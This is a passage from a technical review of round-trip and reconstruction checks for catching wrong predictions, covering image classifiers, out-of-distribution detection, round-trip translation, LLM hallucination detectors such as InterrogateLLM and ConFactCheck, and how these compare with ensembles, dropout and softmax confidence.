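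With the capsule network, the check caught practically every error on noisy or foggy digits but missed 40% of the errors on blurred digits and 34% on rotated ones. Blurred and rotated digits still look much like ordinary digits, whereas noise and fog change most of the pixels and so increase the distance whether or not the classifier is right. The check may therefore mainly be detecting damaged images, since the figures don't include how many correctly classified foggy digits it also flagged.

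The check should use only the predicted class. If the return path receives all the features, it can rebuild much of the image whichever class the classifier has chosen. Of the two ordinary networks, the one that used all the features missed 49.4% on digits with changed contrast, compared with 32.6% for the one restricted to the predicted class.

Frosst and colleagues caution that the method may not extend to more complex images, because images in CIFAR-10 or ImageNet can have similar content and still be far apart in pixel distance. For example, two photographs of dogs may have almost no pixels in common, while two handwritten 4s share many.

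### Wrong answers that rebuild well

A return path that receives too much information can rebuild a photograph accurately even when the prediction is wrong. In *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a generator to rebuild small photographs from an ImageNet classifier's scores for all the classes. The scores preserved a surprising amount of detail, including colors, textures and backgrounds. The rebuilt images looked much like the originals, though some were mirrored or had objects in slightly different places.

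Judged by eye, reconstructions of misclassified photographs were as faithful as those of correctly classified ones. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that the classifier had represented these images well but had drawn the boundary between classes in the wrong place. For example, the scores for a photograph of a wolf might contain enough information to reconstruct the wolf, even if "husky" scores slightly higher than "wolf". The rebuilt image then shows a wolf, and $d_x$ does not indicate that the label is wrong.

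A small $d_x$ doesn't show that the input is familiar either. With a classifier trained to resist adversarial changes, the generator also rebuilt handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-100 photographs, although both networks were trained only on ImageNet.

Teterwak and colleagues also ran an output-side check, though they did not propose it as an error detector. They ran the rebuilt images through the classifier and recorded how often the predicted class stayed the same. With the more robust classifier, it stayed the same for 54% of correctly classified images and 35% of misclassified ones. With an ordinary classifier, the figures were 49.3% and 29.9%.

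A change of class is a weak sign of error. Flagging every change would catch 65% of the robust classifier's errors but also flag 46% of its correct answers, for an AUROC of about 0.60. If the classifier got 200 of 1,000 images wrong, the check would flag 130 of the wrong answers and 368 of the right ones. Only 26% of the flagged answers would be errors, compared with 20% if images were picked at random. Much of the trouble comes from the return path, because a rebuilt image can lose details that the classifier needs even when it looks convincing to a person.

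### How little the label matters to a generative model

A generative model can test a predicted label by calculating how probable the image is under that label, without generating anything. Fetaya and colleagues tested whether this calculation reveals wrong labels, using invertible models that can calculate the probability exactly.

Checking a classifier this way is difficult because the label accounts for so little of the image. A model can be 99.999% confident in one of ten classes if the image takes about 20 bits fewer to describe under that class than under any other. Describing a whole CIFAR-10 photograph takes nearly 11,000 bits, and this total varies between photographs by much more than 20 bits. An unusually low probability for an image therefore mostly indicates a complicated picture, and an accurate classifier can still give a wrongly labeled image an ordinary probability.

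Fetaya and colleagues also blended pairs of images from different classes. A blend of a 3 and a 7 isn't a proper digit, so a good model should give it a low probability. On MNIST, the model mostly did so, accepting all the intermediate blends as real for only 0.5% of the 1,487 pairs. On CIFAR-10, it accepted every blend of all 1,179 pairs, and on average gave the blends a slightly higher probability than real photographs. Its threshold was strict enough to reject 21.4% of the real test photographs.

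To find out why, they placed MNIST digits on backgrounds from CIFAR-10 photographs. The model still classified 98% of the images correctly, but it again rated blends of two images as highly probable. The failure therefore occurs when most of the detail in an image has nothing to do with its class, and is not simply due to the CIFAR-10 classes being harder to tell apart. On plain MNIST images, the class determines many of the pixels, which may also explain why the capsule check works well there.

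These experiments measured probability rather than the distance to a rebuilt image, but comparing images pixel by pixel has the same problem, because an irrelevant background can contribute far more to the total difference than the object that determines the label.

### Hiding part of the image

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Semantic Mismatch under Masking* (Yang, Gao and Xu, 2022) addresses both problems with a method called MoodCat. It hides a random part of the image, and a generator fills the gap according to the predicted label. MoodCat then measures how much the original and generated images differ in meaning, so an acceptable change of color or texture should matter less than a change of object.

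The visible part of the image gives the generator the background, lighting and pose, so it has less to generate. The label should determine what appears in the gap. Suppose a classifier labels a dog as a cat, and the mask covers the dog's head. The generator may draw a cat's head on the dog's body, which makes the mistake obvious.

The check's reliability depends on how much of the image is masked. If the mask covers only one ear, the generator may complete the dog's face from the surrounding pixels and ignore the incorrect label "cat", so the check passes. If the mask covers nearly everything, the generator may draw the wrong background or pose, so the check fails even when the label is correct.

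Yang and colleagues designed MoodCat to detect unfamiliar inputs and report that it outperformed earlier OOD detectors. If an image belongs to none of the known classes, any label it receives is wrong and should produce a mismatch. A familiar image with a wrong label should also produce a mismatch, but an OOD benchmark would count that as a false alarm.

In a follow-up called DiffGuard, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023) use pretrained diffusion models to look for mismatches in meaning. *Beyond Perceptual Distance* (2024), which describes another OOD detector, cites this work.

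### Using rebuilt images only in training

*Network Inversion for Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses rebuilt images to train the classifier, not to check each prediction. The classifier has an extra "garbage" class for inputs that belong to none of the task's classes. At first, this class contains only random noise.

After each pass through the training data, the method searches for images that the classifier would assign to each class. Early in training, a search for a "3" may produce a meaningless pattern that the classifier classifies as a 3. The method adds such patterns to the garbage class and trains the classifier again, weighting the classes differently to compensate for the growing number of garbage images. This repeats until the generated images start to resemble real training images and the classifier's uncertainty about them has dropped.

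In use, the classifier runs once, and an input counts as OOD if it lands in the garbage class. There is no round trip at this stage. The method also calculates an uncertainty from the class probabilities $p_i$. With $m$ classes, including garbage, its formula simplifies to

$$U = \frac{1 - \sum_i p_i^2}{1 - 1/m}.$$

This is 0 if one class has all the probability and 1 if all classes are equally likely. With ten ordinary classes and one garbage class, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 for two classes give an uncertainty of 0.48/0.909, or 0.53. A classifier that is certain of a wrong answer has an uncertainty of 0, so this formula depends on the garbage class to catch confident mistakes on unfamiliar images.

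The researchers trained a classifier on each of four image datasets and tested it on the other three. They report high accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar images, with only a few unfamiliar images assigned to an ordinary class. Averaged over the experiments, the least confident classification of a familiar image was more confident than the most confident mistake on an unfamiliar one. They suggest that a confidence threshold could therefore remove the remaining mistakes. But because these figures are averages, the two groups may still overlap in some experiments.

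### Random-looking images with high scores

The garbage class can cover only a small sample of the meaningless images that a classifier might accept. Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues (2026) show in *Inverting Neural Networks* that such images are easy to find for ordinary classifiers. They searched for images for which a digit classifier gives a chosen digit a probability of at least 0.9 and every other digit at most 0.1. The images found for a single-layer network still looked slightly like digits, but those for deeper networks, including one that classified 99.8% of validation images correctly, looked like random noise.

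One of their methods works backwards through the network and adds random changes from the null space of each layer. A layer that turns the 784 pixels of a digit image into ten scores has a null space with at least 774 dimensions, so the method can make the image look like almost anything without changing the scores.

A return path needs more than the classifier's own scores. Suppose the check rebuilds the input by searching for any image that the network classifies as a 3 with high confidence. The search may find random noise, which is far from the original image, so the input-side check raises a false alarm if the original was a 3. The output-side check passes whether or not the original prediction was correct, because the search selected the noise for being classified as a 3. A generator trained on real digits avoids some of these errors, but it introduces its own assumptions about what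 the image should contain.

Pattichis and colleagues tested only classifiers of handwritten digits, and none of them had a garbage class. Their images also came from a deliberate search, so the experiment doesn't show how often a camera or scanner would produce such an image by chance.

### Recovering earlier layers from the last one

In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) rebuild a classifier's internal features instead of the input's pixels. They train small networks on ordinary images to recover the features of several earlier layers from the last layer before the class scores. If the recovered features differ from those the classifier computed, it may have processed the image in an unusual way.

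They expect an adversarial image to cause a sudden large change at a few layers, so their score depends on how the errors are distributed as well as on their size. If $m$ is the number of recovered layers and $\bar e$ is the average squared error, the score is

$$(\log m - H)\,\log \bar e .$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the errors after a softmax has turned them into shares that add up to one. The first factor is zero if all the errors are equal and grows as one layer's error dominates. For example, errors of 1, 1, 1 and 5 give a score of 0.78, while errors of 2, 2, 2 and 2, which have the same average, give zero. An input that disturbs every layer equally can therefore get a score of zero even if the errors are large.

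On CIFAR-10, the layer-recovery score had an AUROC of at least 0.97 on four of the five attacks tested, and 0.85 on the fifth. Yun and colleagues also measure how much the output changes when they slightly transform the input, and combining the two scores raised the AUROC on the fifth attack to 0.96. On ImageNet, the layer-recovery score's AUROC was between 0.92 and 1.00 on three attacks. The extra networks were much smaller than those of BEYOND, a strong earlier detector. However, an attacker who knew about the combined detector could often evade it.

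These results concern deliberately altered images, and natural mistakes may be harder to detect this way. Teterwak and colleagues' study suggests that a classifier can represent an image well and still choose the wrong class. In that case, all the layers may be consistent with each other, and a recovery test would show nothing unusual.

The detector also reacts to harmless changes in the data. Yun and colleagues found that, under severe shifts, a threshold set on the original data could flag too many ordinary inputs. Setting a new threshold with examples from the shifted data brought the false alarm rate back to between 4.5% and 5.4%, close to the intended 5%. However, this requires suitable examples and doesn't show that the remaining alarms identify wrong predictions.

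### Rebuilding an image without using the prediction

Autoencoders and diffusion models can also rebuild an image. An autoencoder compresses the image into a short code and expands it again, while a diffusion model can add noise to the image and then remove it. The usual versions test the input without using the prediction. If one classifier calls a photograph a cat and another calls it a dog, the reconstruction error is the same for both, so it can't show which classifier is wrong.

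The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) explains that these methods rely on the idea that a model trained only on familiar images should be worse at rebuilding unfamiliar ones. According to the survey, detectors rarely compare pixels because models that rebuild them take a lot of computation to train, and rebuilding internal features is a promising alternative. Galesso and colleagues use a diffusion model to score how unusual internal features are, but they don't test whether the predicted label fits.

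Rebuilding can also serve purely as a training exercise. *Rethinking Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection* (2023) trains a network to fill in hidden parts of images, then detects unfamiliar images by how far their features are from those of the training data. Its AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-100 photographs from similar ones in CIFAR-10 was 0.983. This is strong evidence that the training produces useful features, but the method doesn't check whether a classifier's answer is right.

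Networks often rebuild unfamiliar images fairly well. Lis and colleagues found that autoencoders tend to learn to copy any image at lower quality. The autoencoder in their comparison found only the edges of some obstacles on the road. It detected zebras very well, which they attribute to its sensitivity to edges.

Reconstruction error is especially unreliable for plain images because they contain little detail to lose. Suppose an autoencoder stores only the average of each pair of neighboring pixels. In a familiar photograph of gravel, a pair with brightness 80 and 120 comes back as 100 and 100, so each pixel is off by 20. A blank gray sheet, which the autoencoder has never seen, has brightness 100 everywhere and comes back perfectly. The unfamiliar image therefore has the lower error and is judged more normal than the gravel.

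Models that calculate the probability of an image can fail in a related way. Fetaya and colleagues cite earlier work in which generative models assigned a higher average probability to images from other datasets than to test images of the kind they were trained on.

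## Do round trips reveal errors in language models?

A round-trip translation test sends a sentence into another language and back, then compares the result with the original. It appeals to people who can't read the other language, but for many years most researchers considered it unreliable. Similar tests now check the answers of large language models.

### Translating out and back

*Round-Trip Translation* (Somers, 2005) gives examples of the test wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting translations by Babelfish, a free online translator. In a false acceptance, the phrase "tit for tat" became meaningless Portuguese but came back as "tit for tat". In a false alarm, an instruction to follow a link became acceptable Italian but came back as "Selections this connection in order to watch our Home Page".

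He then tested whether such failures average out over longer texts. He ran four texts of about 100 sentences each through five online translators, and scored the outward translations and the returned texts with BLEU, which measures how many words and short phrases two texts share. The correlation between the two sets of scores was −0.04, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. When he compared three easy texts, including *Goldilocks*, with three hard ones, the correlation was −0.31. Another measure of word overlap gave correlations of 0.61 and 0.59 in the same two experiments, so the result depended on the measure. Somers wanted to repeat the experiments with human ratings.

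He suggests that the translators worked word for word when they couldn't analyze a sentence, which produced poor output but let the return trip recover most of the original words. Zhuo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Round-Trip Translation for Machine Translation Evaluation*, give a simpler explanation. Older systems copied words they didn't know straight into the translation, so an English word left in a German sentence came back unchanged. Like the hidden code in CycleGAN's maps, a copied word allows the input to be recovered from a wrong output.

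To test this, Zhuo and colleagues built translators of the older type for six language directions, in versions that either copied unknown words or dropped them. The correlation between round-trip and outward scores was between −0.90 and −1.00 with copying, and at least 0.99 without it. Kendall's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the systems, rose less, from an average of −0.22 to 0.55. For German to English it was only 0.20 without copying, so one or two systems with extreme scores may account for the near-perfect correlation between scores. The neural translator they examined copied about half as many words, and most of those were names that are the same in both languages.

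Round-trip checks also work better when they compare meanings instead of words. Moon, Cho and Park (2020), in *Revisiting Round-Trip Translation for Quality Estimation*, used BERTScore, which compares words by their representations in a language model and so penalizes paraphrases less than BLEU does. Across 22 English–German systems, with Google's translator used for the return trip, round-trip scores correlated with human ratings at 0.80 using BLEU and 0.95 using BERTScore.

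These figures describe whole systems, averaged over many sentences. For single sentences, the BERTScore version ranked pairs of translations the same way as people about 56% of the time into English and 63% out of English. Guessing would give 50%. Crone, Power and Weldon (2021) also compared meanings in *Quality Estimation Using Round-trip Translation with Sentence Embeddings*. Their method did not match the best ones of the time, but they think the approach may work for some language pairs.

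A network that reads the original sentence and its translation directly predicts human ratings better than round trips do. Zhuo and colleagues compared round trips with COMET-QE, a network of this kind trained on human ratings. For single sentences translated from Chinese to English, the correlation with human ratings was 0.22 for round trips and 0.47 for COMET-QE. From English to German, the correlations were 0.44 and 0.64. Adding the round-trip scores to COMET-QE raised its correlations only to 0.48 and 0.67.

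### Which system makes the return trip

A return translator can hide an error by filling in what the original probably contained. In an example from Moon and colleagues, the forward translation drops two of the three words in "Kim Jong Un" and the back-translation restores them. They think this happens more with translators trained on the same news data as the systems under test. Facebook's system, which was trained on that data, was about as accurate as Microsoft's online translator but slightly less useful as a return translator.

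*Rule-Based, Neural and LLM Back-Translation* (2024) found that round-trip scores between Italian and Ladin, a minority language of northern Italy, were worse when a different model translated the text back. The second model may be a better check because it is less able to undo the first one's peculiar choices, or it may just translate less well.

Zhuo and colleagues tested a mixed return path in a simulated contest between five translation systems, two of which copied unknown words. They averaged each system's score over return trips by all five. The rank correlation between predicted and actual quality rose from −0.15 to 0.55, and the method identified both copying systems. The benefit was less consistent when the contest included no copying systems.

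### Reconstructing the question

*InterrogateLLM* (Yehuda, Malkiel and colleagues, 2024) applies the round trip to factual questions. The language model first sees several example questions with their answers, then answers a new question. For the return trip, each example shows the answer before the question, and a model has to supply the question that fits the new answer. It does this five times, with more randomness each time. An embedding model turns the original and reconstructed questions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the check flags the answer if the reconstructions' average similarity to the original is below 0.91. This is an input-side check because it compares questions.

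SelfCheckGPT checks an answer without a round trip, by sampling more answers to the same question and measuring whether they support the first one. Suppose a model is asked for the cast of an obscure film and names three actors from a famous one. If it repeats those names every time, the samples agree and sampling misses the error. A round trip may catch it, because the model may name the famous film when asked which film had that cast. Sampling can also catch errors that a round trip misses. If a model gives a book's author correctly but a different year each time, the samples disagree, although each answer may still lead back to the right book.

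Yehuda and colleagues asked GPT-3 and two sizes of Llama-2 for the cast of each of 3,000 films and the author and publication year of each of 3,000 books. The models hallucinated in 37% to 87% of answers about films and 38% to 66% of answers about books. All three models are several generations old, so these rates don't describe current models. The table shows the AUROC for detecting hallucinations when the same model made the return trip, when all three models did, and when SelfCheckGPT sampled new answers.

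| Task | Answering model | Same model returns | All three return | SelfCheckGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | GPT-3 | 0.817 | 0.818 | 0.782 |
| Films | Llama-2 (7B) | 0.823 | 0.874 | 0.820 |
| Films | Llama-2 (13B) | 0.801 | 0.842 | 0.794 |
| Books | GPT-3 | 0.709 | 0.710 | 0.685 |
| Books | Llama-2 (7B) | 0.761 | 0.822 | 0.784 |
| Books | Llama-2 (13B) | 0.771 | 0.807 | 0.751 |

The average is 0.780 with the same model, 0.812 with all three, and 0.769 for SelfCheckGPT, so most of the advantage over sampling comes from using other models. Those models don't share the answering model's weights, although they may have learned from much of the same text. Yehuda and colleagues write that a model making both trips can hallucinate "back and forth", linking a question to a false answer and that answer to the same question. They saw less of this with several models.

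A third task, naming the capitals of 181 countries, provides little evidence about the round trip. The round trip's AUROC was between 0.95 and 1.00 for the Llama-2 models, but comparing the question directly with the answer also gave at least 0.95.

The check raises false alarms when an answer fits several questions. Agatha Christie published more than one novel in 1934, so "Agatha Christie, 1934" doesn't identify the book in the question. The check also tends to miss answers that are only partly wrong. For example, a cast list with one invented actor still identifies the film.

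The labels in the film test partly hide that weakness. An answer counts as a hallucination if the names it shares with the true cast make up less than 80% of the distinct names in the two lists. If a film has ten actors and the model lists all ten plus an invented one, the share is 10/11, or 91%, and the answer counts as correct. If the model lists only seven of the ten and invents nobody, the share is 70% and the answer counts as a hallucination. The test therefore measures a mixture of false and missing names.

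### Describing and regenerating code

Round-trip correctness applies the round trip to code. A model describes a working piece of a program in words, then writes new code from the description alone, and the new code has to pass the original's tests. Comparing text or pixels can count a harmless difference as an error, but new code can pass the tests even if it looks completely different from the original, as long as it does the same thing.

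Suppose a function returns the second-largest number in a list. If the model describes it as returning the largest, the function it writes from that description returns 9 instead of 7 for the list 3, 7, 9, and fails the test. The new function can also fail if the description is right but the model writes faulty code from it.

Whether a description passes depends on how thorough the tests are. For the list 3, 9, 9, the second-largest number could be 9 or 3. If no test contains a repeated number, a description that leaves this ambiguous will still pass. The model can also pass by restating the code line by line, which preserves the code's behavior without explaining its purpose. The same model usually writes both the description and the new code, so it may interpret an ambiguous phrase the same way both times, even where a programmer would read it differently. The tests are independent of the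 model, but if they miss a bug in the original function, an accurate description will preserve the bug and pass.

### Regenerating facts and images

*Consistency Is the Key* (Gupta, Panicker and colleagues, 2025) presents ConFactCheck, a method that checks an answer one fact at a time. A tagging program picks out names, numbers and similar details, and a small network writes a question about each. A language model answers these questions, and another checks whether each answer matches the original detail. For example, a sentence that lists Argentina's World Cup wins as 1978, 1986 and 2006 leads to a question about the years. The model's answer gives 2022 instead of 2006, so the method flags the years but not the rest of the sentence.

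This is an output-side check, because it compares facts with regenerated facts. It also includes a confidence test that isn't a round trip. This test flags a fact if the model gave its top five choices for a word similar probabilities, even if the fact matches its regenerated version.

Gupta and colleagues tested ConFactCheck with two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on four datasets. They report the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots the share of alarms that are correct against the share of hallucinations caught. The area expected by chance depends on how common hallucinations are, so these figures aren't comparable with AUROC. Across the eight combinations of model and dataset, ConFactCheck beat the strongest version of SelfCheckGPT in three, tied in one and lost in four. Its largest lead was 0.66 to 0.54, and its largest deficit was 0.86 to 0.92. The researchers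 report that ConFactCheck needs fewer calls to the model, which may be its main advantage.

On the three question-answering datasets, the same model wrote the answers and regenerated the facts, so any false information in the model can affect both the answers and the check. The fourth dataset contains biographies written by GPT-3 and checked by Llama and Qwen. A separate small network writes the questions, but it takes its wording from the sentence being tested. If a sentence wrongly says that Marie Curie was born in Vienna, the question meant to recover her name may ask who was born in Vienna, and the check may flag her name instead of the city.

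Cui, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Image Caption via Cycle-consistent Text-to-Image Generation*, test an image caption by feeding it to an image generator and comparing the result with the original photograph. Their measure, CAMScore, combines differences in pixels, overall content, and the identity, position and depth of objects. The generator is a separate network that doesn't change during the test, so it hasn't adapted to a particular captioner's habits.

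Many images can fit the same caption, so given "a dog on a beach", the generator may draw a black dog when the original photograph shows a white one. To account for this, CAMScore trains a small network on human ratings to decide how much each difference counts.

Its rank correlations with three sets of human ratings were 0.556, 0.375 and 0.575. PAC-S, which compares the caption directly with the photograph, reached 0.543, 0.360 and 0.557. The improvement is small, and some of it may come from the training on human ratings. A comparison with PAC-S after similar training would show how much the generated image adds.

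### Consistent answers can be wrong

In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) tested whether hallucination detectors respond to wrong answers or merely to unstable ones. They gave 16 language models multiple-choice questions in several versions, for example with the options in a different order. They called an answer consistent if two randomly chosen versions had at least an 80% chance of producing the same choice. With ten versions, this requires at least nine matching answers.

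Models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in consistency. On a set of medical questions, Llama2-13B-Chat and Llama3-8B-Instruct were both right about 35% of the time. When the prompt changed, Llama2-13B-Chat changed its choice on 61% of the questions and Llama3-8B-Instruct on 31%. On one question about a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease, Llama3-8B-Instruct chose tetracycline regardless of the order of the options, although the drug has known risks in pregnancy.

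Ganesh and colleagues then ran four detectors on three benchmarks. Three of the detectors use the model's probabilities or internal representations, and the fourth adapts the idea behind SelfCheckGPT. For each model, they compared the average scores of correct and wrong answers, and then those of consistent and inconsistent answers. They conclude that the detectors track consistency rather than correctness.

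The difference between consistent and inconsistent answers was statistically significant in 11 of the 12 combinations of detector and benchmark. The difference between correct and wrong answers was significant in 6, so the detectors carry some information about correctness. None of those six were on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, where most errors were consistent. Significance also doesn't measure how well a detector separates individual answers. Ganesh and colleagues tested only basic methods, and they note that averaging may understate the detectors' power.

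None of the four detectors uses a round trip, so the result doesn't necessarily apply to round trips. Yehuda and colleagues report that SelfCheckGPT's samples often repeated the original mistake. A return trip can catch some of these errors, but not a false association that the model makes in both directions. If a model always gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, it will probably also name Australia when asked which country has Sydney as its capital. The samples then agree and the round trip succeeds despite the error. A second model helps only if it doesn't share the misconception, and common misconceptions appear in the training text of many models. For such errors, Ganesh and colleagues recommend more reliable training data or checking against outside sources.

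### How much of this concerns distribution shift

Zhuo and colleagues came closest to testing distribution shift. Using one neural system and 20 languages, they fitted a formula that predicts a translation system's BLEU score from its round-trip scores, then applied it to new systems, languages and kinds of text. On two unseen systems, the correlation between predicted and actual scores stayed at 0.93 or above, but the average error roughly doubled, from 1.8 BLEU points to about 4. The formula also ranked the original system's scores well on languages that weren't used to fit it.

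The formula was trained on mostly Wikipedia text and did worse on news articles. When it used only round trips starting from the language to be translated, the average correlation over ten language directions was 0.58. From German to English, it put the systems in nearly the right order, with a correlation of 0.95, but its predicted scores were badly off, by an average of 13 points on a variant of BLEU. These results are again averages for whole systems, so they don't show whether a round trip can identify which unfamiliar sentences were translated wrongly.

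The other experiments cover different tasks and prompts, but they don't compare a check's performance on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. That comparison is difficult with language models because users rarely know exactly what text a model was trained on. In the film test by Yehuda and colleagues, every film came out before July 2017, so all three models could have seen text about any of them. A film released after a model's training ended would clearly be unfamiliar.

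## How does the check compare with other uncertainty estimates, and how is an alarm threshold set?

Several other methods can warn of wrong predictions without needing a return path. The most common are softmax confidence, ensembles, dropout sampling and distance in feature space. They respond to different errors, so a prediction can pass one test and fail another.

### What the other methods measure

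Common versions of softmax confidence use the highest class probability or the margin between the two highest class scores. Both come from the same pass as the prediction and need only the class scores, with no retraining or labels. They can reveal a near-tie, such as a wolf that scores slightly higher as "husky" than as "wolf", even when the photograph can be rebuilt well from the scores. A round trip can reveal some confident mistakes. For example, if a network confidently labels a box on the road as "road", a street scene generated from its labels will lack the box.

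An ensemble measures the disagreement between several networks. Each network must be trained separately, but the method needs no labels beyond those used in training and no access to the networks' internals. *Trustworthy MRI Reconstruction via Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification with Sparsity Prior Models* (2026), which compares ensembles with its own method, notes that the disagreement reflects the weights, the optimization and the training data as well as the ambiguity of the measurement.

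The two-pixel camera shows how ensemble disagreement differs from a round trip. Suppose three networks return (3, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 3) for a reading of 2. Each output has a mean of 2, so all three pass the round-trip check with $d_x = 0$, but their disagreement shows that the contrast is uncertain. If all three instead make the image 20% too bright and return (2.4, 2.4), they agree, but the round trip gives $d_x = 0.4$.

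Ensembles' uncertainty estimates also become less reliable under distribution shift. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), a large comparison, found that ensembles did best on most measures, but that every method's uncertainty estimates got worse as the shift grew. *Prediction Accuracy & Reliability* (2024) cites a later benchmark in which no method's uncertainty rose by a reasonable amount under shift. *Robustness via Cross-Domain Ensembles* (2021) found that an ensemble's predicted uncertainty rose with the error at first, then stopped rising while the error kept growing.

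Dropout sampling gets several predictions from one network by randomly switching off some of its units in each pass. Like the spread of an ensemble's predictions, the spread of these samples can expose ambiguous details. But the samples all come from one training run, so they may share its mistakes. A round trip can catch the mistakes that change the measurement. Dropout sampling also requires access to the network's internals and a network that already contains dropout. In *Shifts 2.0* (2022), adding dropout during training made segmentation networks less accurate.

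How much an uncertainty estimate rises under a shift also depends on the network. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2026) tested dropout, and a variant that randomly skips layers, on object detectors. When the images changed from ordinary photographs to tattoos, Faster R-CNN's accuracy fell by about 76% and its uncertainty nearly doubled, while RT-DETR's accuracy fell by 69% but its uncertainty hardly rose.

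Feature-space distance measures how far a network's internal features for an input lie from those for the training data. It takes one pass, but requires access to those internal features and stored information about the training features. The basic version needs no labels, though the staining detector by Oh and colleagues, which uses this kind of distance, needs some correct stains. Distance can flag an unfamiliar input even when its wrong output fits the measurement perfectly, but it can miss a wrong output for a familiar-looking input, which a round trip detects if the output contradicts the measurement.

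Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, explain why a model isn't always likely to be wrong on an input far from its training data. Suppose a model has to decide whether a number is above 50. If its training numbers ranged from 45 to 55, it will probably classify 95 correctly, even though the nearest training number is 40 away. If it trained only on numbers below 10 and above 90, it could have put the boundary almost anywhere between them, so it may get 55 wrong, even though the nearest training number is only 35 away.

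### What they cost

The table shows how many times each method runs the network on one input, including the run that makes the prediction.

| Method | Network passes | What it needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 1 | nothing |
| Distance in feature space | 1 | stored training features |
| Input-side round-trip error | 1, plus one return pass | a return path |
| Output-side round-trip error | 2, plus one return pass | a return path |
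| Fitted curve over five round trips | 6, plus six return passes | a return path and examples to train a classifier |
| Ensemble of five | 5 | five trained networks |
| Dropout sampling | often 20 to 30 | a network trained with dropout |

A return pass through a simple forward model, such as a blur, takes little compute. If the return path is a second network, it may take as much compute as another prediction.

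More passes don't guarantee a better uncertainty estimate. Maganti (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, trained networks to mark blood vessels in photographs of the retina and tested how well uncertainty identified wrongly labeled pixels. Dropout with 30 passes had an AUROC of 0.722, and an ensemble of five networks had 0.833. Test-time augmentation, which flips and rotates the photograph and measures how much the predictions vary, reached 0.881 with six passes. It was also the fastest, at 0.86 seconds per image, compared with 2.65 for dropout and 3.90 for the ensemble. Dropout could be much faster, however, because the network applied it only just before the last layer, and everything before that point could be run once per image.

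### Few direct comparisons under shift

Very few studies compare a round trip with these methods on shifted data. No published study appears to have compared a round trip through a known forward model against an ensemble or dropout sampling under shift. Oh and colleagues compared learned round trips with an ensemble, but on ordinary test images.

The closest evidence comes from stereo matching, where left-right consistency did much worse on unfamiliar scenes than the network's own match strength. Poggi and colleagues also found that most learned confidence measures that take the photograph as input became much less accurate when the kind of scene changed. A learned detector that combines a round-trip check with the original image could have the same problem.

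### When consistency adds to softmax confidence

Softmax confidence takes almost no extra computation, so a check that takes more has to give a classifier information that the confidence lacks. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) studies this for perturbation consistency, a related test that has no return path. The test changes an image in six small ways, such as rotating it by 2 degrees, blurring it slightly or adding faint noise. Its score averages two numbers: the share of changes that leave the predicted class the same, and one minus the average change in confidence. If five of the six changes leave the class the same and the confidence changes by 0.10 on average, the score is (0.83 + 0.90)/2, or about 0.87.

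On undamaged images, the score was worse than softmax confidence at detecting wrong labels in every family of networks. In one family, the score's AUROC was 0.819, compared with 0.876 for softmax confidence. The score needs seven passes instead of one, and in practice took 8 to 15 times as long.

Kalita and Singh explain this with an inequality. Let $\gamma$ be the margin between the classifier's two highest scores before the softmax, and let $\Delta$ be the change in all its scores when the image changes. The predicted class can change only if

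$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta\| .$$

For example, if the top two scores are 5 and 3, the smallest change that closes the gap lowers the first by 1 and raises the second by 1, which has length $\sqrt{2}$. A changed label therefore often indicates a small margin, which the user can already see from the original scores. Consistency adds information only if right and wrong predictions with the same original scores move differently. When Kalita and Singh compared images with similar margins, the size of the movement detected errors with an AUROC of just 0.515.

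They then used CIFAR-10-C, which contains CIFAR-10 photographs with 19 kinds of damage. Across all 19 kinds, the consistency score had an AUROC of 0.828, compared with 0.835 for softmax confidence. Consistency beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11 on the four kinds of noise, but was worse by about 0.04 on blurred images. Noise had made the classifiers very overconfident, and slightly blurring a noisy image removes some of the noise. If the label changes after blurring, the noise probably caused the original label. A score based on the blur test alone reached 0.878 on noisy images, compared with 0.753 for the margin.

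This advantage depended on knowing the shift in advance. Kalita and Singh trained a model to combine consistency with confidence. Adding consistency raised the AUROC on noisy images by 0.13 when the training data included labeled examples of the same kind of noise, but by only 0.002 when the data contained other kinds of damage and no noise.

Consistency can also miss a shift in how common each class is. In one set of retina scans, 8% of the training images showed drusen (small deposits under the retina), but so did a quarter of the test images. One network recognized only 12% of the drusen cases, and its wrong labels for the rest were as stable as any other predictions.

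These results don't necessarily apply to round trips, because a return path can add information that the classifier doesn't have. Perturbation consistency uses only the classifier's scores before and after each perturbation. In image restoration, $d_x$ compares the output with the measurement through a known physical process, and the network usually has no softmax confidence to use as an alternative.

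The study is more relevant to checks that classify a rebuilt image, since the inequality holds for any change to the input. But rebuilding often changes an image much more than a slight blur does, so $\|\Delta\|$ can be large. A changed label then doesn't show that the original margin was small.

### Why a good ranking doesn't give a good threshold

An alarm needs a fixed threshold, which a high AUROC doesn't provide. Suppose a deblurring network makes 100 correct predictions on familiar photographs, with round-trip errors of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 10.0. It also makes ten wrong predictions, with errors of 12, 13 and so on up to 21. A threshold of 9.5 flags five of the correct predictions, a false alarm rate of 5%, and catches all ten wrong ones.

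A new camera then adds noise that doesn't affect the network's accuracy but raises every round-trip error by 8. The correct predictions now have errors between 8.1 and 18.0, so the old threshold flags 85 of them. The wrong predictions have errors between 20 and 29, so they still rank above every correct one and the AUROC remains 1. But only 10 of the 95 alarms are for wrong predictions, compared with 10 of 15 before.

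A shift can also make the threshold miss wrong predictions. If lower contrast in the photographs halves every original round-trip error, the wrong predictions have round-trip errors between 6 and 10.5. The old threshold flags only two of them, although the ranking is still perfect.

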